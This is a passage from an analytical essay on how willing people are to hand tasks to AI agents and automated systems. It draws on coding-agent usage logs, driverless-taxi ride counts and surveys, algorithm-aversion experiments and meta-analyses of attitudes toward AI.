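Usage data from OpenAI's Codex, a rival to Claude Code, provide a check on some of these answers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed Codex use up to June 2026. All of them worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and the company benefits if customers believe that delegation to agents is spreading fast. Weekly users had grown more than fivefold since January. Yet among people who used either ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation and almost everyone at OpenAI.

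Surveys and usage records give almost the same answer about how many people run only one agent at a time. In the Stack Overflow survey, 69% said they used a single agent in their current workflow. In one week of June, 67.4% of organisational and 63.9% of individual Codex users never had two agents working at once. Ajzen and Fishbein's principle would lead us to expect a close match, because the survey question was about something specific and easy to remember. The survey and the records covered different people, though, so part of the agreement may be luck. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 10.7% ran one agent at a time, and nearly 29% ran five or more at some point in the week.

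In the Codex study, the share of individual users who had asked for at least one piece of work that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An AI classifier estimated the hours, using a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train models on their requests. People who asked for this much work may still have supervised the agent while it ran, and later requests in a conversation tended to be smaller, as users refined what they had asked for.

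Heavier use could also have produced part of this rise without any change in the kind of task people hand over. Suppose 1% of all requests are for more than eight hours of work. Someone who makes two requests a month has a 2% chance of making at least one that large, while someone who makes thirty has a 26% chance. Measuring the share of requests that are this large, instead of the share of people who ever made one, would avoid this problem.

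Independent records show a similar trend in who writes the code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of about 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, links each conversation to the code that went into the project. Measured over two-week periods, the share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99% of that code rose from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September. But programmers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns analysed, and only 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into the projects.

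Counting interruptions as well as corrections raises the 45.7% only to 50.2%. Most programmers seem to wait until the agent has stopped before telling it what is wrong, so interruption rates measure only a small part of their supervision. On this evidence, a programmer can let an agent write everything and still reject much of it. The dataset covers public projects, where contributors may behave differently from employees working on private company code.

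Survey answers about paid work are a little more conservative. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had fully written about 47% of it, but only about 22% of developers put the share above 80%. These figures are rough. Respondents chose from broad ranges, and the averages for the survey's three kinds of code add up to 112%. JetBrains sells programming tools, including some that use AI.

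Among developers who mainly used Claude Code, 32% said agents had written more than 80% of their code. This does not show how many let agents work unsupervised, because a developer may let an agent write all of her code and still read every line before using it. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with Stack Overflow's survey, in which 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run alone.

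### Fear of driverless cars and the number of rides

Survey answers and behaviour seem to differ more for driverless cars. AAA, the American motoring organisation, interviewed more than 1,000 drivers in January 2025. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66% a year earlier. The share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13%, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

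Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from September 2025 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The figures come from the state regulator, to which Waymo has to report, so they are harder to present selectively than a company's own announcements.

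Both can be true because a busy taxi service needs only a small share of the population. The table shows an imaginary city with a million adults.

| Imaginary city | Adults who are afraid | Share of the rest who ride weekly | Rides per rider | Rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 5% (20,000 people) | 1 | 20,000 |
| Next year, same fear | 60% | 5% (20,000 people) | 2 | 40,000 |
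| Next year, more fear | 70% | 5% (15,000 people) | 2 | 30,000 |

In the last row, rides have grown by half even though more people are afraid and fewer people ride. The real numbers are at least as compatible with this pattern. California has about 30 million adults, so even if a different adult had taken each of the 357,000 weekly rides, only about 1.2% of adults would have ridden in a given week.

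Many rides come from regular customers. Waymo (2026) introduced an invitation-only membership for those who "rely on us most". Members pay a monthly fee and get faster pickups and money back on rides. Rewards like these can raise the number of rides without attracting any new riders.

A University of Southern California survey asked 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County about their opinion and use of driverless taxis between February and May 2026, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Most were sceptical about the taxis' safety, and 5% had recently used one. In a county of nearly ten million people, 5% of adults is several hundred thousand customers. Still, 95% had not recently ridden in one, so most respondents' behaviour was consistent with their doubts.

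Some people who are afraid of self-driving vehicles may still ride in them. CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) reported that 53% of drivers in the AAA survey said they wouldn't ride in one at all. Since 61% were afraid, at least 8% of drivers were afraid but didn't rule out a ride. The share is larger if some of those who refused were unsure rather than afraid. A person who tells a survey she is afraid and later takes a driverless taxi has not contradicted her answer.

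Survey questions about driverless cars also cover several different choices. AAA interviewed drivers, many of whom would have had to give up driving themselves. A taxi passenger hands over the driving whether a stranger or a machine is in control. The experiments on control suggest that this difference matters, since people were at least as reluctant to hand a decision to another person as to an AI. AAA's sample left out people who don't drive, who may have the most to gain from a driverless taxi.

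Newer polls ask different questions. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. A Texan who takes a driverless taxi every week may have more reason than most to want stricter rules. The latest national report, Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, describes Americans as warming to the technology, though many remain hesitant. Fear may therefore have fallen since AAA's interviews in January 2025, 20 months before Waymo's record month.

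Ride counts can also change for reasons unrelated to how passengers feel about driverless cars. Waymo's Californian rides averaged around 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, about 9% below June, then rose by roughly 24% in September. Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways for more than two months and began returning them only at the end of July. It is much more likely that passengers responded to slower journeys than that a quarter more people lost their fear in a month. Hubbard also found that 47.9% of the miles driven in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1%. One possible reason is that the company added cars faster than it gained customers, so fleet size is also a poor guide to demand.

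### People missing from the records

A usage log doesn't include people who never opened an account, so it can't show whether they distrust the system, have no use for it or have never heard of it. Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas in September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so most people in a national survey could not have taken one of its taxis near home. It would be wrong to count them as unwilling, or to count every Waymo passenger as a supporter of automated driving. A company could learn more by asking people within the service area who have the app but never book.

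Users who quit also drop out of the data, which can make the remaining users seem to have changed. For example, 100 people might start using a coding agent. Eighty are cautious and turn off approvals in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 do so in 60%, for an average of 20%. By the 750th session, only eight of the cautious users and twelve of the others remain, so the average is 40%. A graph of the average against experience would show it doubling, even though no individual user had become more willing to delegate.

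Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to a gradual build-up of trust. That may be right, but following the same users from their first session to their 750th would test it better than comparing averages at each level of experience. Researchers would also need to know when and why users left, to distinguish those who gave up because the agent deleted their work from those whose projects ended.

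Even a change among people who keep using a system may have some other cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after coding agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Without that comparison group, it would have seemed that working with agents made people less careful. The developers who worked with agents wrote longer descriptions of their changes and tested their code somewhat more.

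### Settings, employers and misunderstandings

Records of what users allowed are better evidence of willingness when the users had to choose it. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approvals switched off when the default was to ask for approval. In most of those sessions, someone had changed the default. The default introduced in August 2026 replaces the user's approval with an automated check that blocks actions it classes as risky, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps. Later records will therefore include many people who never made a choice, as happens with automatic enrolment in savings plans.

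Researchers could use the change to study how much inertia affects delegation. Existing users who had chosen a setting kept it, while those who had not were moved to the new default. If most of the second group stayed with the default, but few people had chosen to turn off approvals when doing so took effort, inertia would probably explain much of the difference. It would not explain all of it, because the new mode includes a safety check that was absent when users simply skipped approvals. Some users may have wanted to delegate all along, but only to an agent that another system was checking.

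Users may not have chosen the setting themselves. Garner Health, an American company, made the mode without step-by-step approval the default for all 550 employees. It could count from its records how many changed the setting back, if it let them, but not how many would have chosen it in the first place. Similarly, 17.3% of organisational users had tried Codex, compared with under 1% of individual users, and this difference may reflect employers' decisions about what to buy and encourage. OpenAI's staff work where agents are cheap to use and managers favour them, and Johnston and colleagues accept that the staff's habits are not typical of other organisations.

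Finally, users may not know what they have handed over. In June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code through a command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. About 5% of users had rules that allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that looked narrower, such as one allowing any Python program. But a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, so Anthropic considers such rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything. A user who wrote one to stop being asked about a harmless test may believe she still approves anything dangerous.

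Passengers can also make the opposite mistake and think a driverless taxi's software works entirely on its own. Waymo's cars stopped for help from a remote human team 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, although some of those stops may have happened with no passenger aboard. Ride totals don't distinguish people who ride because they believe a human will step in from people who ride because they think no human is involved.

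Researchers could find out how common such misunderstandings are by asking users what their agent may do without permission and comparing the answers with their settings. If many users are wrong, the logs would still be an accurate record of what the software did, but they would be a much poorer guide to what people had agreed to. Questioning passengers before and after a ride can similarly show how their beliefs change, which a count of rides cannot.

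## How experience changes willingness

Experience can make people more or less willing to delegate to an automated system, depending largely on what they expected of it. Usage records are weak evidence of this effect because users choose how much experience they get. Experiments in which researchers decide what each participant sees provide better evidence.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

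*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well past applicants had done at the school. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the results, another saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the next ten students, and earned $1 for each forecast that was close enough.

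The model outperformed people in all five experiments. In the largest, 1,036 people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were almost twice the size of the model's. *Reproducing the original findings* reanalyses the data from that experiment and gives the number of people in each group who bet on the model.

| What participants saw before choosing | People | Bet on the model |
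|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of people who had not seen the model forecast bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly change how often people bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model forecast more accurately. Dietvorst and colleagues found that even these people were significantly less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen it forecast, in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

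People turned away from the model partly because they had expected far too much of it. Participants with no practice thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true figure was six. Those who had seen its forecasts guessed about 15. Experience therefore made people's opinion of the model more accurate, but it also led more of them to make the worse bet, which was on their own forecasts. Experience also lowered people's opinion of their own forecasts, and on average they still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

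A wish to decide for oneself can explain at most part of why people bet on themselves anyway. In another of the experiments, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant, so they gave up the decision either way. Seeing the model's errors still made them less willing to choose it.

### Software that gets better

These participants chose only once, right after the practice round. They also thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which is a good reason to forgive a human's errors but not a machine's. Later researchers tested what happens when the machine visibly improves.

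Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, asked 452 people to forecast the number of calls to a call centre, with advice from either prediction software or an industry expert. They measured how far people moved their forecasts towards the advice, not whether they delegated the forecast. Someone who first estimates 5,000 calls, is advised 6,000 and settles on 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

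| What participants knew of the adviser | Weight on software | Weight on expert |
|---|---|---|
| Had not seen its forecasts | 75% | 58% |
| Had seen eight forecasts with steady errors | 40% | 64% |
| Had seen eight forecasts with shrinking errors | 64% | 55% |

The fall from 75% to 40% supports the earlier finding that people turn away from software after seeing it make mistakes. There is weaker evidence that they treated the expert differently after the same errors, because the gap between 40% and 64% was only marginally significant.

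The improving software started badly, with an error of 12%, and ended about as accurate as the other version. Its average error over the eight rounds was slightly larger (6.3% compared with 5.5%), yet it had more influence. People seem to have judged it by its improvement. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from experiments with 905 people. The preference for humans over AI shrank significantly when both showed improvement, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales.

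One bad forecast may also do little lasting damage to people's reliance on an algorithm. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had participants manage flood defences for ten rounds, with advice from an algorithm or an expert. The first piece of advice cost anyone who followed it 30% of their budget, and the rest was good. The analysis covered the 87 of 100 participants who passed attention checks. After the bad advice, reliance on the algorithm did not fall further than reliance on the expert, and by the tenth round it had risen more, by about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means adopting the advice completely.

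The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable extra fall for the algorithm. If there was none, the reason may be that every forecast came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could see that the first mistake was unusual. Berger's participants had only the eight forecasts to go by.

### Forty decisions instead of one

*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 143 German students could change their minds about using an algorithm after every result. In each of 40 rounds, they either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall, or delegated the prediction to the algorithm, which they knew was right 70% of the time. Guesses were right about half the time, and a correct prediction paid 50 cents, so guessing instead of delegating cost an average of 10 cents a round.

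The students delegated 25% of their decisions in the first five rounds and 51% in the last five. The algorithm never changed, so the rise can't be due to it getting better. Most of the increase came in the first ten rounds, and delegation did not rise significantly after the twentieth. Even at the end, students made about half of the decisions themselves, although the algorithm would have earned them more.

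This result and the one from Dietvorst and colleagues are both consistent with experience correcting people's mistaken beliefs, although they appear to conflict. The forecasters who ranked states had overestimated the model and were disappointed when they saw its results. The students already knew how accurate their algorithm was, but Filiz and colleagues think that they overestimated their own ability and learned this from their results.

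The students also had unusually good feedback. After each round they saw what they had earned and what they would have earned by always delegating. A traveller who chooses her own flight rarely learns which one an AI agent would have booked. But the study had no comparison group without this feedback, so some students may have delegated more because they were tired of making predictions.

### Repeating what paid

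Earnings alone can also change people's willingness to delegate. RC Trust (2026), a research centre, describes first results from a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis of four games in which helping others can cost a player money. Players could delegate their choices to an AI after setting its rules, goal, training data or prompt. In all four games, they were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. The results come from a conference talk about a programme designed for 3,200 participants, and RC Trust's account does not give the size of the effect.

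Players who judge an AI by their earnings in such games can draw the wrong conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by betraying a cooperative partner than by cooperating. A player whose AI betrayed such a partner might credit the AI with a profit that came from the partner's willingness to cooperate.

The pricing game run by Normann and colleagues shows how experience can discourage delegation that pays on average. Although participants had seen how the algorithm performed in earlier research and had practised against it, delegation fell from one game to the next. It fell by about five percentage points among those who could delegate only by handing over all pricing, and by about two among those who could override the algorithm. Average earnings per round in the first group were as follows:

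| | Competitor used the algorithm | Competitor set prices personally |
|---|---|---|
| Participant used the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Participant set prices personally | 95 | 50 |

On average, the algorithm earned more whatever the competitor did, but many participants who used it had bad experiences. In the first game, 59% of those whose algorithm faced a human earned less than the average participant in a game between two humans. Some competitors had learned to undercut the algorithm repeatedly, which reduced its user's earnings to about 21 a round. These competitors also lost money by doing this, and Normann and colleagues suggest that they wanted to beat their opponent. A participant who stopped delegating after such a game was responding sensibly to her own experience, even though the algorithm earned more on average.

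*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes repeated delegation as a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. Each time, a person chooses between acting herself and delegating, sees the payoff and updates her estimates of the two options. In simulations, a standard learning rule that keeps trying options whose payoffs are still uncertain came close to the best policy. Trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, according to the paper.

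The odds in the share-price experiment show how much repetition this can take. Someone who guesses has a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the algorithm over five rounds, and about a 4% chance over 40. People can easily make 40 small purchases, but few take out more than a handful of mortgages, so for decisions of that size most have to rely on other people's results.

The evidence that people stick with their first choice is weaker. In the chess study by Nargund and colleagues, the 21 players usually kept the same role from one turn to the next. But the baseline for the researchers' prediction model implies that they switched in roughly 39% of decisions, so the habit was not strong. Both roles also left part of each move to the AI. Players may have stayed in a role because it was working, which is hard to distinguish from habit. Researchers could separate the two by randomly making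 some people's first choice give poor results and seeing who kept it.

### Four things called familiarity

Studies use the word "familiarity" for several kinds of experience, which can affect willingness differently.

| Kind of familiarity | How to measure it | What a person could learn about a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of it | Ask whether she recognises the name | Its reputation |
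| Having used it | Check logs, or assign people to use it | How much effort it saves |
| Having seen its accuracy | Show its choices beside the outcomes | How often it picks the wrong flight |
| Understanding it | Test her on how it works and fails | Which trips are likely to confuse it |

People can use an automated system often without knowing much about it, or know about it without having used it. In the Rutgers survey, daily users of AI did hardly better than other people on a quiz about it. A passenger can ride in driverless taxis for a year without learning how often they crash, while someone who has never ridden in one may have read the accident statistics. Berger and colleagues call software "familiar" when people have seen how accurate it is.

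*Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) examined several kinds together. The researchers asked 327 people to forecast an American stock market index a month ahead, showed them an algorithm's forecast and let them revise their own. A random group of 177 also read that the algorithm was more accurate than professional advisers about 80% of the time.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Overall, I am familiar with algorithms." The statements covered both receiving estimates from algorithms and knowing how algorithms produce them, so the score combined use with understanding. People who scored higher tended to trust algorithms more, with a correlation of 0.35, and those who trusted algorithms more tended to give the advice more weight. Familiarity with forecasting the stock market was not significantly related to trust.

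Mahmud and colleagues found a small link between familiarity and reliance. Their estimates imply that, among people who did not see an accuracy claim, someone one standard deviation above average in familiarity gave the advice about three percentage points more weight because of greater trust. Familiarity had no significant effect on reliance beyond this effect through trust.

Even the link between familiarity and trust does not show that familiarity creates trust, because the researchers did not assign anyone to become familiar with algorithms. People who trust algorithms may use them more and so become familiar with them, or an interest in technology may produce both. People who tend to agree with questionnaire statements would also score high on both. Another reason for caution is that the experiment's "algorithm" forecast was the average of six human experts' predictions, so knowing how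 algorithms work could not have helped anyone judge it.

The accuracy claim is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. It raised trust, and the link between familiarity and trust was about twice as strong among those who read it. Yet some participants misunderstood the claim. One wrote that the algorithm had "an 80% accuracy rate", although the claim was only that it usually beat professionals, who may themselves be far from accurate. Telling people about a system's performance can increase their trust without giving them a correct idea of how often it fails.

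### Who becomes experienced, and what changes meanwhile

Experienced users may delegate more than new users only because cautious users quit early, as may have happened with coding agents. Randomly assigning experience, as Dietvorst and Berger did, removes this problem. A study of driverless taxi passengers could instead compare each person's answers before and after a ride. Researchers would still need a group who answered twice without riding, in case a news story changed everyone's opinion in between.

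People who volunteer for such a ride are also likely to be less afraid than those who refuse, so even a real increase among them may not apply to the rest of the public. A passenger may also be more enthusiastic right after a safe ride than three months later, when she has to decide whether to pay for another. The experiments by Dietvorst, Berger and Filiz each ended within one session, so they can't show whether a change of mind lasts.

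Over longer periods, people may become more willing to delegate because the system itself improves. Nargund and colleagues describe longitudinal research, including work by Jin and Uchida, in which willingness to delegate grew as AI became more capable. This could happen even if people learned nothing from using it. Comparing new and experienced users of the same version can help separate the effect of experience from that of improvements to the system. Suppose 30% of new users and 45% of experienced users delegate a task in January, and 40% and 55% do in July. The ten-point rise among new users can't come from their own experience with the product. The 15-point gap between the groups might, but it could also exist because more willing people kept using the product.

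### When reliance becomes complacency

Greater reliance can also result from inattention. Users may stop checking an agent's work because its record justifies less checking, or because they have stopped thinking about it. Their behaviour looks the same in both cases, so a rise in automatic approval among experienced programmers, for instance, could reflect either learning or complacency.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and how much effort checking takes. Suppose checking a booking takes a traveller $1 worth of effort and always catches a wrong date.

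| Booking | Chance of a wrong date | Cost of the mistake | Expected loss without checking | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train ticket, early version of agent | 5% | $60 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Train ticket, improved version | 1% | $60 | $0.60 | No |
| Non-refundable flight, improved version | 1% | $900 | $9.00 | Yes |

A traveller is right to stop checking train tickets once her automated agent has improved. If she also stops checking flights because she has got out of the habit, she is being complacent, even though she is using the same agent with the same good record.

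A short record can also mislead her. If the agent gets 5% of dates wrong, there is a 36% chance that her first 20 bookings will all have the right dates, and she may conclude that it never makes this mistake. The problem is worse with mistakes that she would discover only by checking, such as a fare that was slightly too high. Once she stops checking, the agent's record will seem perfect however often it overpays.

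People accept bad advice when they can't easily see that it is wrong. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which nearly 80% of participants agreed with incorrect advice on criminal law from a computer system. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see, such as those a patient's doctor uses behind the scenes. Growing reliance on a system may therefore mean that its errors are rare, or only that its users seldom find out about them.

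Incomplete feedback can also make people rely on a system too little. In Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, Professor de Véricourt argues that people who override algorithms may have failed to learn how to use them well, because they learn only from whether the predictions prove correct. They do not always distrust machines in general. A doctor who follows software's advice to operate sees the result, but if she rejects the advice, she may never find out whether operating would have been better. Her doubts about the software can therefore persist even if it is usually right.

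To distinguish learning from complacency, researchers need to observe what users do when a system's accuracy changes. They could secretly add a few harmless errors to an agent's work and count how many users catch them after a week and after six months. They could also make the agent less accurate at one kind of task. Users who have learned from experience should then check that task more closely, while complacent users would not.

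## What the meta-analyses show

Across several hundred experiments, people have responded slightly less favourably to AI than to a human doing the same job. The results vary so much that this average is a poor guide to any particular decision. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of *d* = −0.21. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who judged the AI would give a higher rating than someone who judged the human about 44% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if people had no preference.

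### How researchers combine experiments

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies into a common unit, such as Cohen's *d*, and averages them, giving more weight to more precise results. For example, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) weighted each result by the inverse of its variance. Suppose a small study finds *d* = −0.5 with a variance of 0.04, and a large one finds *d* = −0.1 with a variance of 0.01. Their weights are 25 and 100, so the weighted average is −0.18.

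That calculation assumes both studies measured the same underlying preference, which is unlikely if one was about parole and the other about music. A random-effects model therefore adds the variance between studies to each study's own variance, which makes the weights more equal. With as much variation between studies as Zehnle and colleagues found (0.25), the large study would get only slightly more weight than the small one, and the average would be −0.29.

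*Descriptive Statistics*, the output of the analysis code that Zehnle and colleagues published with their article, gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.14 for the average effect. The prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall, is much wider, from −1.20 to 0.78. Its lower end is about as strong as the dislike of computers ordering drone strikes in Bigman and Gray's experiments, while its upper end is a clear preference for AI. If the true effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer the AI in about a third of such studies. More research of the same kind would estimate the average more precisely, but people's responses would still vary as much between different uses of AI.

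### How much the AI decides and whom it replaces

In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, aversion was stronger when the AI had more autonomy. The average effect was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy. For AI with limited autonomy it was −0.05, which is too close to zero to show aversion.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a similar pattern in 287 results, which averaged −0.15. They distinguished AI that gives advice people can ignore from AI that carries out a task with little or no human intervention. Acceptance was 0.17 lower for AI that acts, and 0.34 lower after they accounted for other differences between the studies. On the larger estimate, someone shown an advisory AI would have about a 59% chance of responding more favourably than someone shown one that acts.

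These comparisons are between studies that may also differ in setting. For example, researchers may have studied autonomous AI in courtrooms and advisory AI in shops. Statistical adjustment removes only the differences that the reviewers recorded. But experiments that randomly varied who had the final say, such as the dating study by Schaap and colleagues, also found that people wanted to keep that say, so autonomy probably explains at least part of the pattern.

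The choice of human alternative mattered about as much. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.27 when researchers compared AI with a human expert, and 0.01 when they compared it with a non-expert. About 81% of the results involved an expert. If half had, the overall average would have been about −0.13. The overall average therefore depends partly on the alternative that researchers chose, and it may exaggerate aversion in everyday decisions such as booking travel, where few people who turn down an AI agent have a professional to use instead.

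People also responded to how good the AI was. The average was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better, though the true value in the last case could easily be zero. For 275 of the 440 results, the dataset doesn't record how the AI's performance compared with the human's, so many participants may have had to guess which was better.

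### Whether aversion comes from the method

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". According to the abstract, effects shrink overall as studies gain ecological validity, meaning closeness to real situations. The published code output includes separate tests of several realistic features.

| Feature of the study | Average with it | Average without it | Results with it |
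|---|---|---|---|
| Measures behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | 67 |
| Gives participants a financial stake in their answers | −0.16 | −0.22 | 52 |
| Takes place in the field | −0.25 | −0.21 | 21 |
| Shows more than written text | −0.26 | −0.20 | 43 |

Aversion was slightly weaker in studies that measured behaviour or used payments, and slightly stronger in field studies and in studies that showed participants more than text. None of these differences is statistically significant.

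A combined measure of realism could still show a trend that may not be detectable when each feature is tested separately. For example, researchers could give each study one point for measuring behaviour and another for using payments. Each feature alone might weaken aversion too little to detect, while studies with both might differ clearly from studies with neither. The result would depend on which features the researchers counted, because adding points for field settings or richer presentation could weaken the trend.

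The separate tests are too imprecise to show whether resistance is an artefact of unrealistic studies. The estimated difference between behaviour and other measures is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.25, so measuring behaviour might remove the aversion entirely or make it slightly stronger.

There is better evidence that it matters whether the same participants judge both the human and the AI. The average was −0.38 when they did, compared with −0.19 when different people judged each. Showing people both options may make them think harder about what a human offers that software lacks. But Li and colleagues found almost no difference between the two designs after accounting for other features, so even this result is uncertain.

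### When people prefer AI

An average close to zero can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) analysed 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to explain these differences. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. The average was 0.27 (favouring AI) when both conditions held and −0.50 (favouring humans) otherwise.

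MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task that meets both conditions, because AI can search large amounts of data and customers don't need it to understand them as individuals. In therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, people want someone to recognise their particular circumstances. A traveller might trust software to find the cheapest fare but want a person to plan her honeymoon.

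The researchers checked their account by dividing the decisions at the median for each condition. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these averages:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Capability made a large difference when people had little need for personal treatment, but almost none when they wanted it. This supports the claim that better performance alone will not persuade people to accept AI. Aversion was strongest where AI seemed less capable and personal treatment mattered little. The reason is less clear, but a few extreme results may be responsible. A separate analysis used the original dividing lines but left out eight outliers, and the average for this group was then −0.47, close to the averages for the other two negative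 groups.

Results varied even in the favourable group, where the 80% prediction interval ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so some studies of capable, impersonal AI should still find that people prefer a human. The account describes a tendency across types of decision, and other factors, such as who has the final say, can outweigh it.

It still did better than some alternatives. Qin and colleagues had 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional each of 93 decisions was, and neither rating helped identify decisions where people preferred AI. Zehnle and colleagues also found little difference between objective tasks (−0.19) and subjective ones (−0.26). These findings are evidence against Castelo and colleagues' view that acceptance depends mainly on whether a task seems objective, unless people treat objectivity as a sign that AI will be good at the task.

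### Why the reviews disagree about words and deeds

Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, which suggests that people accept AI less readily in practice than in principle. Zehnle and colleagues instead found slightly less aversion in behaviour than in attitudes, though the difference may be due to chance.

Both could be right if preferences for or against AI are weaker in behaviour than in attitudes. Suppose Cohen's *d* for attitudes averages 0.4 for fraud detection and −0.6 for therapy, where positive values favour AI, while behaviour averages 0.2 and −0.3. Behaviour is then less favourable to AI than attitudes are for fraud detection alone, but less unfavourable when the two tasks are averaged, at −0.05 instead of −0.10. Preferences could be weaker in behaviour because a rating can record a slight preference, whereas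 a choice also depends on price, effort and habit, which add variation between people and so make *d* smaller.

The reviews also cover different studies, and their results differ on more than behaviour. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while robots had the most negative average in Zehnle and colleagues' data (−0.83, from 13 results). Given disagreements this large, the reviews' different findings on what people say and what they do could simply reflect which tasks and machines each one included.

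The definition of behaviour varies too. Li and colleagues include the intention to use AI, so some of what they count as behaviour is only what people said they would do. They found averages of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, which did not differ significantly. After they accounted for other features of the studies, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes, but 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra money. Together, these estimates imply that acceptance would be about 0.09 higher in a paid choice than in an unpaid expression of attitude. This assumes that payment affects attitudes and behaviour equally, which they did not test. People may also use AI more when accuracy earns them money because they want the better answer, without liking AI any more than before.

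The review by Gelbrich and colleagues is the most useful on this question because it separates intentions from behaviour. It analysed 943 results from customers who dealt with robots, chatbots or algorithms instead of human staff. It reports effects as correlations (*r*), and small values of *r* are about half the equivalent *d*. The table shows responses to the algorithms themselves and leaves out opinions of the companies that use them.

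| Response to the algorithm | Average *r* | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisals, such as trust | −0.15 | 96 |
| Intentions | −0.25 | 21 |
| Behaviour | −0.03 | 48 |

The gap between intentions and behaviour is too large for chance to explain easily. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of automated service but still choose it, or buy from it, as they would with a person. This is the best support in any of the reviews for the idea that people accept AI in practice even when they say they object to it.

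The evidence is limited because only 92 of the 943 results concern behaviour. Of these, 17 measure things such as how accurately customers performed a task, which is weak evidence of their willingness to use AI. Another 24 concern behaviour towards the company, such as buying its products, but someone may buy shoes from a shop with a chatbot without caring about the chatbot. For behaviour towards automated agents of all kinds, the average *r* was −0.02, with a confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.07. The lower end is equivalent to a *d* of about −0.24, so these results do not rule out an aversion as large as the average that Zehnle and colleagues found.

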